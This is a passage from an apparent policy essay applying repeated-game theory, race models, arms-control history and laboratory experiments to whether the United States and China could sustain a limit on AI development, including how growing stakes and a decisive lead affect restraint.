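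Suppose instead that a single round of cheating gives the cheater a 75% chance of being first for the rest of the race. The term (1−p)(0.5−x)(A−B) then becomes (0.5−x)(A−B), because the better odds apply whenever AGI arrives. At p = 0.9, where restraint previously held comfortably, the gain from a breach rises from 5.6 to 23.6, which exceeds the 18 on the other side. The threshold rises from 0.79 to 0.92, or an average wait of about 13 rounds. Restraint can still hold in this version if the wait is long enough, but that need not be true if the breach itself wins a permanent prize.

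This may help to explain why another RAND paper is more pessimistic about repeated play. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation brings the highest economic growth but both choose sabotage. He then adds "wonder weapons" that follow from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike, each of which makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes cumulative shared risks, such as misuse or loss of control.

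Abraham and colleagues find that more rounds can help, as the folk theorems also suggest. The results are compatible because repetition has two effects. It gives a victim more chances to punish cheating, but it also gives the cheater more time to use what it gained. The first effect dominates when every round starts afresh, as in Axelrod's tournaments. The second can dominate if gains accumulate and eventually produce a weapon that removes the victim's ability to punish.

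### Near and distant supremacy

In an older model, a lead can accumulate and the players' choices affect when the race ends. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies a race of W development steps towards supremacy in some field of AI. Safe players advance one step per round and take precautions that reduce their payoff. Unsafe players skip them and advance 1.5 steps per round, so they finish in two-thirds of the time, but they risk a setback that wipes out their winnings. A third type, the reciprocator, plays tit for tat.

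The researchers used an evolutionary model in which simulated players tend to imitate whichever strategy earns more per round, and calculated how common each strategy becomes in the long run. When supremacy was 100 steps away, unsafe players still made up 81% of the population despite facing a 75% risk of a setback, and reciprocity made no difference. When supremacy was a million steps away, reciprocity worked even if outsiders rarely detected unsafe development.

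The payoff formulas in the group's revised version, *To regulate or not* (2019), show why. Take a prize of 10,000 for supremacy, a market worth 4 per round, safety costs of 1, a 10% chance per round of exposure for unsafe players and a 50% risk of a setback. The average payoffs per round are:

| Steps to supremacy | Two reciprocators, each | Unsafe player against a reciprocator | Unsafe player against an always-safe player |
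|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51 | 76 | 76 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.005 | 0.998 | 1.088 |

In the long race, the prize hardly matters because players get most of their payoff from the market in each round. A player gains by cheating a rival that always plays safe, but not by cheating a reciprocator, which starts cheating back in the second round. In the short race, that response comes too late. The reciprocator falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up, so the unsafe player takes the whole prize, just as it would against a rival that never responded.

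Han and colleagues compare averages per round, which exaggerates the contrast. In the short race, the unsafe player earns 76 per round for about 67 rounds, or roughly 5,070 in total. Two reciprocators each earn 51 per round for 100 rounds, or 5,100 in total. At this level of risk, the two strategies do almost equally well over the whole race. The unsafe player comes out ahead in the table because it finishes sooner, so the result depends on the time saved being valuable. If the risk of a setback were lower, the unsafe player would have the higher total too.

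The model also gives the first mover an extreme advantage. A player who shows restraint for one round against a cheater loses the entire prize, even though the two finish almost level. This is close to Aschenbrenner's premise that a tiny lead decides everything, so the model cannot be used as independent support for that premise. The model does add that the same reciprocal strategy protects restraint when supremacy is far away but not when it is near.

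Han and colleagues also argued that if players race harder when they think supremacy is near, announcing that AGI is about to arrive could itself speed up the race and weaken precautions. *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly argues that the national security narrative in *Situational Awareness* makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. The repeated game supports part of this criticism, because mutual racing is always an equilibrium. If an argument persuades each government that the other will race, both can end up racing even when p is high enough for restraint. But the criticism does not show that AGI is distant or that a lead would be harmless.

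Real people seem to respond to their rivals in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a two-person version that lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each further round. An unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a participant would make one in the next round. Participants who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

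These patterns emerged from exploratory analysis, and the preregistered hypotheses failed. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% did not make participants play more safely, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Participants also played for themselves, not for governments. Still, the influence of race position is a reason for caution about models in which the two sides start level after every breach.

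*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard deciding whether to accept a moratorium. The more likely a country is to lose if both behave alike, the more harm it must expect from a disaster before a moratorium becomes attractive. Suppose that racing carries a 10% risk of disaster, that winning safely is worth 1 and losing 0, and that racing alone improves the odds of winning by a factor of about 1.65. A frontrunner with a 70% chance of winning would keep a moratorium if it put the harm from a disaster at 0.18 or more, while the laggard would keep it only at 1.75 or more. A single threshold for both states can therefore hide that one is much closer to breaking the moratorium than the other.

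## Do growing stakes wear restraint down?

In the models so far, ordinary AI progress is worth the same in every round until AGI arrives. In reality its value will probably grow. The gain from breaking a limit would then grow each year, but so would the losses that follow a breach. If all these payoffs grow at the same rate, restraint becomes easier.

### Why steady growth helps

Suppose every payoff grows by a factor G each round. At G = 1.2, mutual restraint brings 3 in this round, 3.6 in the next and 4.32 in the one after. The value of keeping restraint is now:

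R + δGR + (δG)²R + … = R/(1−δG)

A breach brings T once and a growing P from then on:

T + δGP + (δG)²P + … = T + δGP/(1−δG)

These are the sums from the ordinary repeated game with δG in place of δ, so the condition for restraint becomes:

δG ≥ δ*

(If δG is 1 or more, the future losses add up without limit and outweigh any single gain.) The condition is the same in every round because growth multiplies the temptation and the losses equally.

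With the usual payoffs and constant stakes, a state with δ = 0.4 would breach the limit. If the stakes grow by 25% a round, δG reaches 0.5 and restraint just holds. If the stakes instead shrink by 20% a round, a state with δ = 0.6 has a δG of only 0.48 and breaches a limit it would have kept at constant stakes.

In continuous time, a growth rate g simply offsets impatience and the hazard rate:

(r+h−g)Δ ≤ ln(1/δ*)

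With r at 5% and h at 0.5 a year, the longest tolerable response lag was 15 months. If the stakes grow by 30% a year, it rises to 33 months. Growth faster than r + h would make any lag tolerable if the calculation were taken literally, but that is mainly a reason not to project such growth for ever.

Laboratory evidence suggests the opposite. In *Collusion in growing and shrinking markets*, Abbink and Brandts (2006) had pairs of participants compete on price as rival firms. Demand grew at a constant rate in one version and followed the same path in reverse in the other. Participants colluded significantly more when demand was shrinking. Abbink and Brandts conjectured that the prospect of rapidly vanishing profits disciplined the participants. People may therefore not give future growth the weight it has in the formula, although governments with planning staffs might weigh it more carefully.

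Growth can also bring in new competitors. Vasconcelos, in *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets*, found that the threat of a newcomer can completely undermine collusion between existing firms, even if all the firms, including the newcomer, could collude after it entered. If the value of AI rose enough to draw a third country into the race, a limit between Washington and Beijing could be undermined in the same way.

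### When the temptation outgrows the losses

The formula requires the gain from cheating, T−R, to grow at the same rate as the benefit of mutual restraint over racing, R−P. Suppose δ = 0.8 and both start at 2, but the gain from cheating grows by 20% a round and the benefit of restraint by 10%. At first the gain from cheating is 2 and the discounted future loss is 14.7, so the limit looks very safe. After 23 rounds, however, the gain exceeds the loss and remains larger in every later round.

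If both governments can foresee the crossover, the limit fails before it arrives. In the round just before it, neither side has any later restraint to lose by racing, so both race. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, as it does when an agreement has a known final year. Here the agreement unravels even without an end date, as long as both sides know the growth rates.

Gan's model of an AI pause has a related problem, because deterring a breach takes more and more monitoring while the payoffs stay fixed. In his example, cooperation lasts 18.9 months. It lasts 25.5 months if both countries do verified safety research during the pause, which makes cooperation more valuable, and 31.8 months if the cost of monitoring is halved without that research.

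A growing R does not help if P grows just as much. *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle* makes this point about firms with little production capacity. When demand is high, such firms earn more even in a price war, so rising demand can reduce what a firm loses by cheating. Similarly, AI might become so useful that a country does well even in an open race. If P rose from 1 to 2 while T and R stayed the same, δ* would rise from 0.5 to 0.67.

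Some deterrents may not grow with the stakes. If the value of a secret training run doubles, for example, a researcher's fear of colleagues' disapproval might not. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) concluded in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that governance below the national level is insufficient when the rewards of harmful conduct outweigh the sanctions that norms impose.

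### Booms and slumps

Stakes can also rise temporarily. Economists have studied this case through collusion, in which firms tacitly keep prices high and punish a price-cutter with a price war. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) assumes that demand varies at random and that firms observe its current level before they set prices. A firm that slightly undercuts the others captures the whole market, which is worth more when demand is high, but loses future collusive profits. Because current demand doesn't predict future demand, that loss is the same in a boom as in a slump. Above a certain level of demand, the gain from undercutting is therefore larger than the loss.

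At that point the firms can keep colluding by lowering the agreed price until undercutting it is no longer worthwhile. If they can choose only between the full monopoly price and open competition, they compete in booms. This also weakens collusion at other times, because a firm that cheats has less future profit from collusion to lose.

The same thing can happen to two states. Suppose δ = 0.6, the payoffs are the usual ones, and a coin toss sets the stakes in each round at 0.4 or 1.6 times their normal level. If the states always kept restraint, a state that breached would lose 3 in expected future payoffs. The temptation in a high-stakes round is 3.2, so they race. But once both expect to race in every high-stakes round, a state that breaches in a low-stakes round loses only 0.6, less than the temptation of 0.8, so restraint fails in every round.

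The two states could prevent restraint from breaking down by loosening the limit in high-stakes rounds. If the looser limit provided three-quarters of the full limit's benefit and left three-quarters of the temptation to cheat, restraint would hold throughout, but only barely. For a cap on computing power, this assumes that raising the cap narrows the gap between what the rules allow and what a cheat could achieve.

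Rotemberg and Saloner's evidence fits their theory but doesn't prove it. In an earlier version of their paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), they looked at the railway cartel on the route from Chicago to New York. Its worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, the three years with the heaviest rail shipments of wheat between 1880 and 1886. Lower prices may have attracted traffic, but demand for rail would have risen anyway because the competing lake route was closed to ships for 58 to 69 days of the April–December season in those years. However, the lake route was also closed for 58 days in 1883, when the cartel held.

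Rotemberg and Saloner assumed that a boom does not help firms predict future demand. Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, assumed that demand moves in a cycle, so firms can foresee a decline. The gain from cheating is still greatest in booms, but collusion is hardest in recessions, because a price war then destroys relatively little future profit. At the same level of demand, prices are lower when demand is falling than when it is rising.

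The direction in which the stakes are changing therefore matters as well as their size. *Collusion Over the Business Cycle* (1997) found that the highest prices colluding firms can sustain tend to rise during fast growth if that growth usually continues, and to fall if it usually reverses. A surge in AI's value would likewise strain a limit less if both governments took it as a sign of further growth.

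### A known peak

Now suppose the stakes double each round until a known peak, then drop to a quarter of the peak and stay there. Let δ be 0.6, and let the payoffs be the usual ones multiplied by the current stakes.

At the peak, where the stakes are k, a state gains 2k from a breach. It then loses 2 × k/4 = 0.5k in every later round without restraint, and these losses total 0.75k when discounted to the time of the breach. Restraint fails because the gain is larger than the loss. After the drop, restraint can hold again, because a breach gains only 0.5k and the discounted future loss is still 0.75k.

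In the round before the peak, each state knows that both will race in the next round whatever happens now. A breach therefore risks only the restraint that would follow the peak, starting two rounds later. The table shows this reasoning worked backwards from a peak of k = 64.

| Rounds before the peak | Stakes | Gain from a breach | Future loss | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 128 | 48 | Fails |
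| 1 | 32 | 64 | 28.8 | Fails |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 17.3 | Fails |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 10.4 | Fails |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 6.2 | Fails |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 3.7 | Fails |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 2.2 | Holds |

The failure at the peak spreads to the five rounds before it but no further, because with each step back the temptation halves while the future loss shrinks by only 40%. The ratio of loss to temptation therefore rises by a factor of 1.2 (δG) per step back. Restraint does worse when the stakes climb slowly to a known peak than when they climb fast. If they grew by only 50% a round, δG would be 0.9 and the ratio would fall with each step back, so restraint would fail in every round up to the peak.

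Rotemberg and Saloner's remedy also works here. Suppose the two states plan to relax the limit to nine-tenths of its full benefit and temptation in the round before the peak, and to three-eighths at the peak. Each state then has just enough reason to keep each relaxed limit, and the prospect of losing these limits is enough to sustain full restraint in all the earlier rounds.

Restraint is also easier to sustain when the states don't know when the stakes will drop. Suppose they see the current stakes but don't know whether the next round will bring another doubling or the drop. If the chance of a drop is the same every round, restraint can hold throughout as long as that chance is no more than about 69%. A state that breaches at stakes of 64 might be doing so at the peak, but it might also forfeit cooperation at stakes of 128 and beyond.

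### Capability does not reset

In all these examples, the two sides can return to restraint as equals after a period of racing. Firms can do something like this after a price war, since they still have the same factories and face the same customers. But a state that cheats on an AI limit keeps the model it trained. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms. Each firm's capability is the sum of its past development, and a pause leaves it unchanged.

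Such a stock weakens the punishment for a breach. Suppose one round of cheating gives the cheat a head start worth an extra e in every later round of racing, so that it gets P + e instead of P. The condition for restraint becomes:

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P−e)

With the usual payoffs, the threshold is 0.5 without a head start and 0.67 when e = 1. When e = 2, the cheating state gets 3 in every later round, the same as it would get from restraint, so no amount of patience can sustain the limit. If better AI helps build the next generation, e may grow faster than the other payoffs, and a limit could then fail even while the value of cooperation grew steadily. If ideas spread quickly to the rival, as Gan assumes, e shrinks over time and the threshold is lower.

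Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, built an early race model around accumulated knowledge because existing repeated-game models of arms races left it out. A leading state and a laggard can each pay for research in every round. A discovery adds permanently to a state's knowledge, which benefits that state in every later round. Any discovery may also be "transformative AI", after which the winner gains and the loser suffers forever. Neither state knows in advance how much knowledge transformative AI will require. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both.

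In the cooperative equilibrium, the laggard stops its research and the leader hands over one older discovery for every new one it makes. The gap between them stays constant, so the laggard can still threaten to rejoin the race if the leader stops sharing. Cash payments can fail because they let the gap grow. Eventually the leader is so far ahead that it has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and resumes racing earlier, and the deal can unravel back to the start. The same backward reasoning applies when the last round is known, but here the growing stock of knowledge triggers it.

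Whether both states will cooperate depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both accept the sharing deal when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the laggard prefers to race, and if it is three or more ahead, the leader stops sharing. Higher stakes can help cooperation. If the penalty for losing the race is 1 a round instead of 4, and all else is equal, the leader won't share whatever the size of its lead, because it no longer fears a race enough.

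This bargain differs from a mutual US–China cap because the leader keeps developing while the laggard gives up its chance of winning. It also seems to suit two states better when one is clearly ahead than when each expects to lead. Relative position is also central to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a later paper by Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe. It found that when the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

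### Steady growth or a single peak?

One argument that the stakes will grow steadily is that AI has many uses. Stafford and Trager note that research already brings immediate benefits across the economy, from defence to marking homework. By contrast, almost building a nuclear bomb has little value. New AI capabilities could keep adding to those benefits for decades, and expert-level AI would open up further research rather than finish it. A state that broke a limit would then always have larger future benefits to lose.

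Those who expect the stakes to peak think one stage of development will matter far more than the stages before and after it. Gan's scenario has such a stage. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. On his capability index, the first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A state that needed three months to answer a breach would have time to do so only once during the second half. Afterwards the stakes could fall sharply, because one side had won or because both had the technology and a further lead was worth as little as extra warheads were to the superpowers of the 1980s.

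Measuring AI progress cannot show which of the two patterns holds, because a smooth rise in capability can still produce a sudden change in strategic value. A model slightly better than its predecessor might be the first that could locate an enemy's missile submarines. The economic benefits of AI could grow steadily while its military value peaked. That would weaken restraint, because the gain from cheating would peak too, while much of what a cheating state stood to lose would grow only as fast as the economy.

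The value of most of what AI does now is better described as growing steadily than as building to a decisive peak, so this growth is a weak reason to expect a limit to fail soon. A peak becomes dangerous when both governments agree on its date. As long as they think it could come next year or in ten years, neither can be sure that a breach is well timed. A forecast that both believed, or a test that showed exactly how much capability was still missing, would remove that doubt and could undermine a limit years before the peak.

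## Does a longer horizon always favour restraint?

In the RAND model, restraint is easier the further away AGI is. But if a breach could win a decisive advantage straight away, a government that cares more about the future also has more to gain from cheating, because the winner would enjoy its dominance in every later round.

### When patience makes cheating pay

Suppose a breach brings T for one round, as before. With probability q, the breakout probability, the cheating state then holds a decisive advantage worth W in every later round. Otherwise the other side responds in time and both race for P. The rounds after the breach are worth qW + (1−q)P on average, so restraint holds if:

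R ≥ (1−δ)T + δ[qW + (1−q)P]

The right-hand side is the average payoff per round from a breach, with earlier rounds weighted more heavily. The table gives this average for the usual payoffs and W = 10. Restraint gives a payoff of 3 per round.

| Breakout probability q | Breach at δ = 0.5 | Breach at δ = 0.8 | Breach at δ = 0.95 | Restraint holds if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | δ ≥ 0.5 |
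| 10% | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 | δ ≥ 0.65 |
| 20% | 3.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 | δ ≥ 0.91 |
| 30% | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.8 | Never |
| 50% | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.5 | Never |

When the breakout probability q reaches (R−P)/(W−P), which is 22% here, the rounds after a breach are worth as much on average as rounds of restraint. From that point on, the threat of a race deters nobody, and no amount of patience can sustain the limit. Once q passes 44%, the later rounds are worth more on average than T, so the average payoff from cheating rises with patience. A larger prize lowers these cut-offs sharply; if W were 100, a q just over 2% would rule out restraint. Whether restraint can last therefore depends heavily on how decisive an AI lead would be.

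In the table, an impatient state never keeps a limit that a patient one would break, because cheating brings an immediate gain. But a secret AI programme might cost money for some time before it produced anything useful. Suppose the cheating state gets only 2 in the first round, less than the 3 it would get from restraint. With q at 30%, restraint now holds only when δ is below 0.59, so a government that plans far ahead is more likely to break the limit than one that wants quick results.

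The formula also applies the same δ to restraint and to dominance, which assumes that whatever ended one would end the other. A crisis over Taiwan could destroy an AI limit, but it might not dislodge a state that had already won. Suppose δ is 0.8 for restraint and racing but 0.95 for dominance. With q at 10%, a breach is worth 27.6 and restraint 15. If δ were 0.8 for everything, the breach would be worth only 12.6, less than restraint. A limit is therefore especially fragile when the relationship may end soon but dominance would last.

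A faster response does not have this drawback. It raises δ and gives the cheating state less time to break out, which lowers q.

### Conflict as an investment

Models of war contain the same mechanism. In *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, Powell (1993) studied two states that repeatedly decide how much to spend on arms and whether to attack each other. He found conditions under which neither attacks, but this peace rests on deterrence, which requires more arms when the states are patient.

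For example, suppose an attack loses the attacker 30 units and conquest gains it 10 in every later round. At δ = 0.8, conquest is worth 40 today, so an attack is worthwhile only if the chance of victory is above 75%. At δ = 0.95, conquest is worth 190 and a 16% chance is enough. The defender then has to buy enough arms to keep the attacker's chance of victory below about 16%, rather than 75%.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, explained how two well-informed states could fight even though both would gain today by settling. By settling, the states divide what is available now but give up the chance of a permanent advantage. If doing better today makes a state stronger tomorrow, the gains from winning grow over time.

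*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) extended this reasoning to an indefinite number of rounds. In its model, two sides compete for a prize in every round, and both must pay for arms even if they settle. Open conflict destroys part of the current prize. The loser drops out for good, so the winner takes every later prize without having to arm.

Suppose the prize is 100 a round, each side spends 10 on arms, conflict destroys 40% of the current prize, and the two sides are evenly matched. If they settle, each gets 50 minus 10, or 40 a round. If they fight, each can expect 30 minus 10, or 20, in the current round. In later rounds the winner gets the full 100 and no longer spends on arms, so each side's expected payoff is 50 a round. Fighting therefore lowers a side's expected payoff by 20 now and raises it by 10 in every later round, which balances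 out at a discount factor of δ = 0.67. States more patient than this fight rather than settle, the reverse of the result under grim trigger.

The cost of arms causes this reversal. If the two sides could live in peace without arming, each would get 50 a round from settlement, and conflict would bring a loss now and no gain later. An AI cap that left both countries paying heavily for idle data centres, in case the other broke the cap, would give each a reason to end the rivalry through conflict. A cap that let both spend less would weaken that reason.

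McBride and Skaperdas assume that the two sides cannot agree on long-term disarmament, and that a defeated side cannot punish the winner. In their 2009 working paper of the same title, they acknowledged that punishment strategies might sustain disarmament in some related settings. Conflict would probably remain an equilibrium there too, at least for some discount factors. Their result therefore does not refute the folk theorems, which apply when a victim can still retaliate.

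The result also depends on how destructive conflict is. McBride and Skaperdas hold the destroyed share fixed, while *The Costs of Conflict* lets destruction grow with the quantity of arms and finds that this makes cooperation more likely. In the numerical example, if conflict destroyed 80% of the current prize instead of 40%, the states would settle at any δ up to 0.8.

### A long future gives states more to haggle over

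So far, restraint has been a single option with a fixed payoff, but two governments negotiating an AI limit would have many versions to choose from. They could set the same computing cap for both countries or let each keep its current share, and they could count existing chips or only new ones. Each government would prefer the version that required it to give up the least.

Suppose every version of the limit provides a total benefit of 6 a round, which the two states can divide in different ways. With T = 5 and P = 1, each state complies only if its own share is at least 5 − 4δ. At δ = 0.5, only an equal split of 3 each is enforceable, so the states have no division to bargain over. At δ = 0.8, either state's share can be anywhere from 1.8 to 4.2. More patience makes more deals possible, including lopsided ones that each state may hope to impose on the other.

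In Fearon's model, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, then enforce the chosen deal in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The bargaining is a war of attrition in which each state holds out for its preferred deal, and neither gets the benefits of cooperation until one gives in. A longer shadow of the future makes the deal easier to enforce, but it can also prolong the bargaining.

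Let x be the first state's annual share of a benefit of 1 under the deal it prefers, and y its share under the other deal. Let c₁ and c₂ be what the two states lose each year without cooperation. If the dispute does not end immediately, the expected wait for agreement is:

(x−y) / {r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x−y)]}

In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0 and both costs are 5, so winning the argument is 20% better for a state than giving in. When the states discount at 10% a year, the average wait is one year, and they have a 63% chance of agreeing within a year. At 5% the average wait is two years, and at 1% it is ten. A lower discount rate raises the value of permanently winning better terms, while a year of delay does as much harm as before.

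These figures come from the equilibrium with the longest delays, and in other equilibria the states may agree much sooner. The result is also less certain if states can compromise by offering any division of the benefits. In some bargaining models they then agree immediately, whatever the discount rate, while in others they still agree only after long delays. Negotiators could adjust a cap on computing power in small steps, so an AI negotiation need not become a contest between two fixed proposals.

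Fearon also found that states settle faster when the gains from cooperation will last only a short time. A two-year AI limit might therefore be easier to agree on than a permanent one, but it would be harder to keep as its end approached. A deadline for the negotiations avoids this trade-off because it does not shorten the agreement. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the concessions that produced a deal in May 1967 only when the American negotiators' authority was about to expire.

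### Bargaining over arms in the early Cold War

Fearon used the US–Soviet arms competition of the 1950s and 1960s as his main example. Both superpowers expected to face each other for a long time, so the standard theory predicts that they would cooperate once each could monitor the other. Monitoring was an obstacle at first, because the Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory and the Truman and Eisenhower administrations argued that nobody could enforce disarmament without them.

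But better monitoring would not have been enough. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet bloc's economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". He did not want to give up American bargaining power for little in return. Fearon reads this as a decision to bear the cost of the arms race in the hope that Moscow would back down first. A government that did not care about the distant future would have had less reason to wait.

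The two countries reached agreements where monitoring was easy. They spent six years negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many inspections to allow. In 1963 they settled for a ban that left out underground tests, since each could detect the other's tests in the atmosphere without inspectors. By the time of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), satellites had made it possible to count missile launchers. The hardest arguments were then about which missiles to count, how the two sides' levels should compare, and where each side could put its missile defences.

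The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded instead that most American officials in the 1950s preferred an unrestricted arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching with Moscow. If he is right, no achievable terms would have satisfied them, so they were not holding out for better ones. Dulles's memo supports Fearon's reading, but one memo cannot show what a whole government wanted, and Fearon called his assessment preliminary.

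His model also gives reason not to infer too much from the subjects that governments argue about. Governments have little reason to bargain seriously over an agreement they do not expect to be able to enforce, so they may instead sign vague statements or discuss how to make monitoring possible. The US–China dialogue on AI looks more like this than like a dispute over the terms of a cap. But it would look much the same if one or both governments did not want a cap at all.

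### What happens when laboratory games get longer

Experimenters can change the chance of another round while holding everything else constant, which historians cannot do with the discount rates of Cold War rivals. Dal Bó did this in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005) with prisoner's dilemma games that ended by a random rule, and compared them with games of a known, fixed length.

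Dal Bó found that the prospect of another round, known as the shadow of the future, significantly reduced opportunistic behaviour, and that the expected number of rounds did not explain the reduction.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many experiments of this kind. People cooperated more when cooperation could be an equilibrium, but that alone was not enough to make them cooperate. This agrees with the earlier calculation that cooperating when δ is just above δ* requires great trust in the other side. The same economists' *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011) found that when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it faded to low levels as players gained experience.

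All these players could punish a cheat on equal terms in the next round. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley tested a game in which one side grows stronger. Player A proposes how to divide a resource worth 1, and player B accepts or fights. If they fight, each player loses 0.2, and the winner keeps the whole resource for the rest of the game. A has a 30% chance of winning a fight in the first round and a 70% chance from the second round on.

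This creates a commitment problem, in which a deal that both prefer fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. A would like to promise B a generous share for ever, but once A is stronger it will offer much less. When the game has a 70% chance of continuing after each round, fighting at once is worth about 2.13 to B, while accepting the entire resource in the first round and A's poorer offers afterwards is worth only 1.56. When the chance of continuing is 30%, B should accept any first offer of at least 0.73, because the game will probably end before A's poorer offers begin.

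Tingley recruited 36 students for each version and paid them according to their results. Each student played a series of opponents, then repeated the series. The table shows how often player B rejected the first offer.

| Offers | Series | 30% chance of continuing | 70% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | First | 55% | 54% |
| All | Second | 51% | 63% |
| 0.7 or more | First | 24% | 43% |
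| 0.7 or more | Second | 35% | 61% |

With experience, players fought more in the game with the longer future. The evidence is strongest for generous offers, because players in both versions rejected most low ones. For all offers together, the difference in the second series was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). Behaviour also stayed far from the theory's predictions, which were that B would reject every first offer in the longer game and that A would offer 0.73 in the shorter one. Even in the second series, A's offers in the shorter game averaged 0.63.

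McBride and Skaperdas found an effect in the same direction in an experiment where neither side was declining. Participants chose between a certain payoff from settlement and the uncertain result of a conflict. They chose conflict more often as the chance of further rounds rose, and the difference was clearest in comparison with a one-round game.

The experiments suggest that a longer future makes people cooperate more when a rival can punish them later, but fight more when the winner gains a prize that the loser can no longer contest or when a rival is about to become stronger. The evidence on fighting is thinner, since it comes from two small sets of experiments rather than a large literature.

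### AI races with people and language models

The AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han combines an uncertain end with a prize for finishing ahead. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment with language models and gives the full rules. An unsafe move again advances a player 1.5 steps, and a safe move advances them 1. The player with more steps at the end wins 100, and tied players share it. The race has a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

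An unsafe move also gives a higher immediate payoff. Against a safe opponent it earns 2.4, compared with 1.0 for a safe move, and against an unsafe opponent it earns 2.0, compared with 0.6. But it raises the chance of a setback, which wipes out everything a winner has earned. That chance is the maximum risk multiplied by the share of the player's moves that were unsafe. Players who finish behind face no setback.

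These rules make even a tiny lead decisive. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose the safe move get 59 each. If one makes a single unsafe move and the other plays safe throughout, the player who took the risk finishes half a step ahead and gets 110.4. When the maximum risk is 90%, one unsafe move in nine creates only a 10% chance of a setback, so that player can expect about 99, compared with about 103 when the maximum risk is 60%. This small difference may help explain why raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not make participants play more safely.

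The uncertain end protects restraint only if the opponent gets a chance to respond. From round five on, a player who makes an unsafe move in a tied race has a 20% chance of winning the prize because the game ends before the opponent can respond. If the stopping chance were 5%, the opponent would nearly always have time to catch up. Both experiments kept the stopping chance at 20%, so neither tested whether a longer horizon leads to more restraint. In the human experiment, players who began with an unsafe move tended to make more of them later, which suggests that early choices persist.

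Pham and colleagues tested seven language models in races with two to five players. They checked whether the models understood the game before interpreting their choices. A model could recall the rules well and still lose track of who was ahead or miscalculate the expected payoff. Some choices also changed when the researchers supplied correct arithmetic or relabelled the possible answers, though the rules stayed the same.

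The models had no common strategy. Two models with similar overall rates of unsafe play could react differently to risk, to an opponent's last move and to their own position. Pham and colleagues limit their conclusions to the models and prompts they tested. A language model racing in this game is therefore poor evidence that a government would race, especially if a different label on the same choice could have made the model hold back.

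### From students to governments

Tingley's students earned about $17 on average in the short version and $24 in the long one, for roughly an hour's work. They did not have to consult ministries or satisfy voters or generals. Tingley saw no clear reason why political leaders should react to a longer future in the opposite way, and thought that people with more experience of shifting power might behave more as the theory predicts. But he had not tested this, and he cited earlier work in which different groups of participants sought different information before deciding.

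Such experiments are better evidence that a mechanism exists than of how strong it is. If students with no hostility toward each other fight more when the future is longer, governments could do the same without hatred or misunderstanding. The 61% rejection rate can't be used to estimate how often a state would break an AI limit.

Experimenters also tell players the odds, but governments would have to estimate them. With δ = 0.8 and the payoffs used above, a government that put the chance of a successful breakout at 10% would keep the limit, while an equally patient one that put it at 30% would break it. Intelligence agencies could easily disagree by that much about a technology nobody has built yet.

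## Would an AI lead be decisive, and could it be made less so?

In the earlier example with W = 10, no amount of patience could sustain restraint once the breakout probability q reached 22%. Nobody can measure q, but breaking it into steps shows where people disagree. A cheating state has to gain a lead unseen, keep it long enough to matter, turn it into usable power and escape retaliation. Multiplying the probabilities of these four steps gives q, as long as each is estimated given success at the earlier steps.

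If each step has a 70% chance of success, q is 24% and restraint is impossible. Halving the chance of any one step lowers q to 12%, and a δ just under 0.7 is enough for restraint, so a rival does not have to block every step. But the steps may succeed or fail together, because an AI system that could design new weapons might also find ways to disable the forces that would retaliate.

### The case for a decisive lead

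The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014), meaning a technological lead large enough to dominate the world completely. Bostrom thought that whether one project could gain such a lead depended largely on how quickly AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If that transition took days or weeks, one project would probably complete it before the next had begun it, but if it took decades, several would probably advance side by side.

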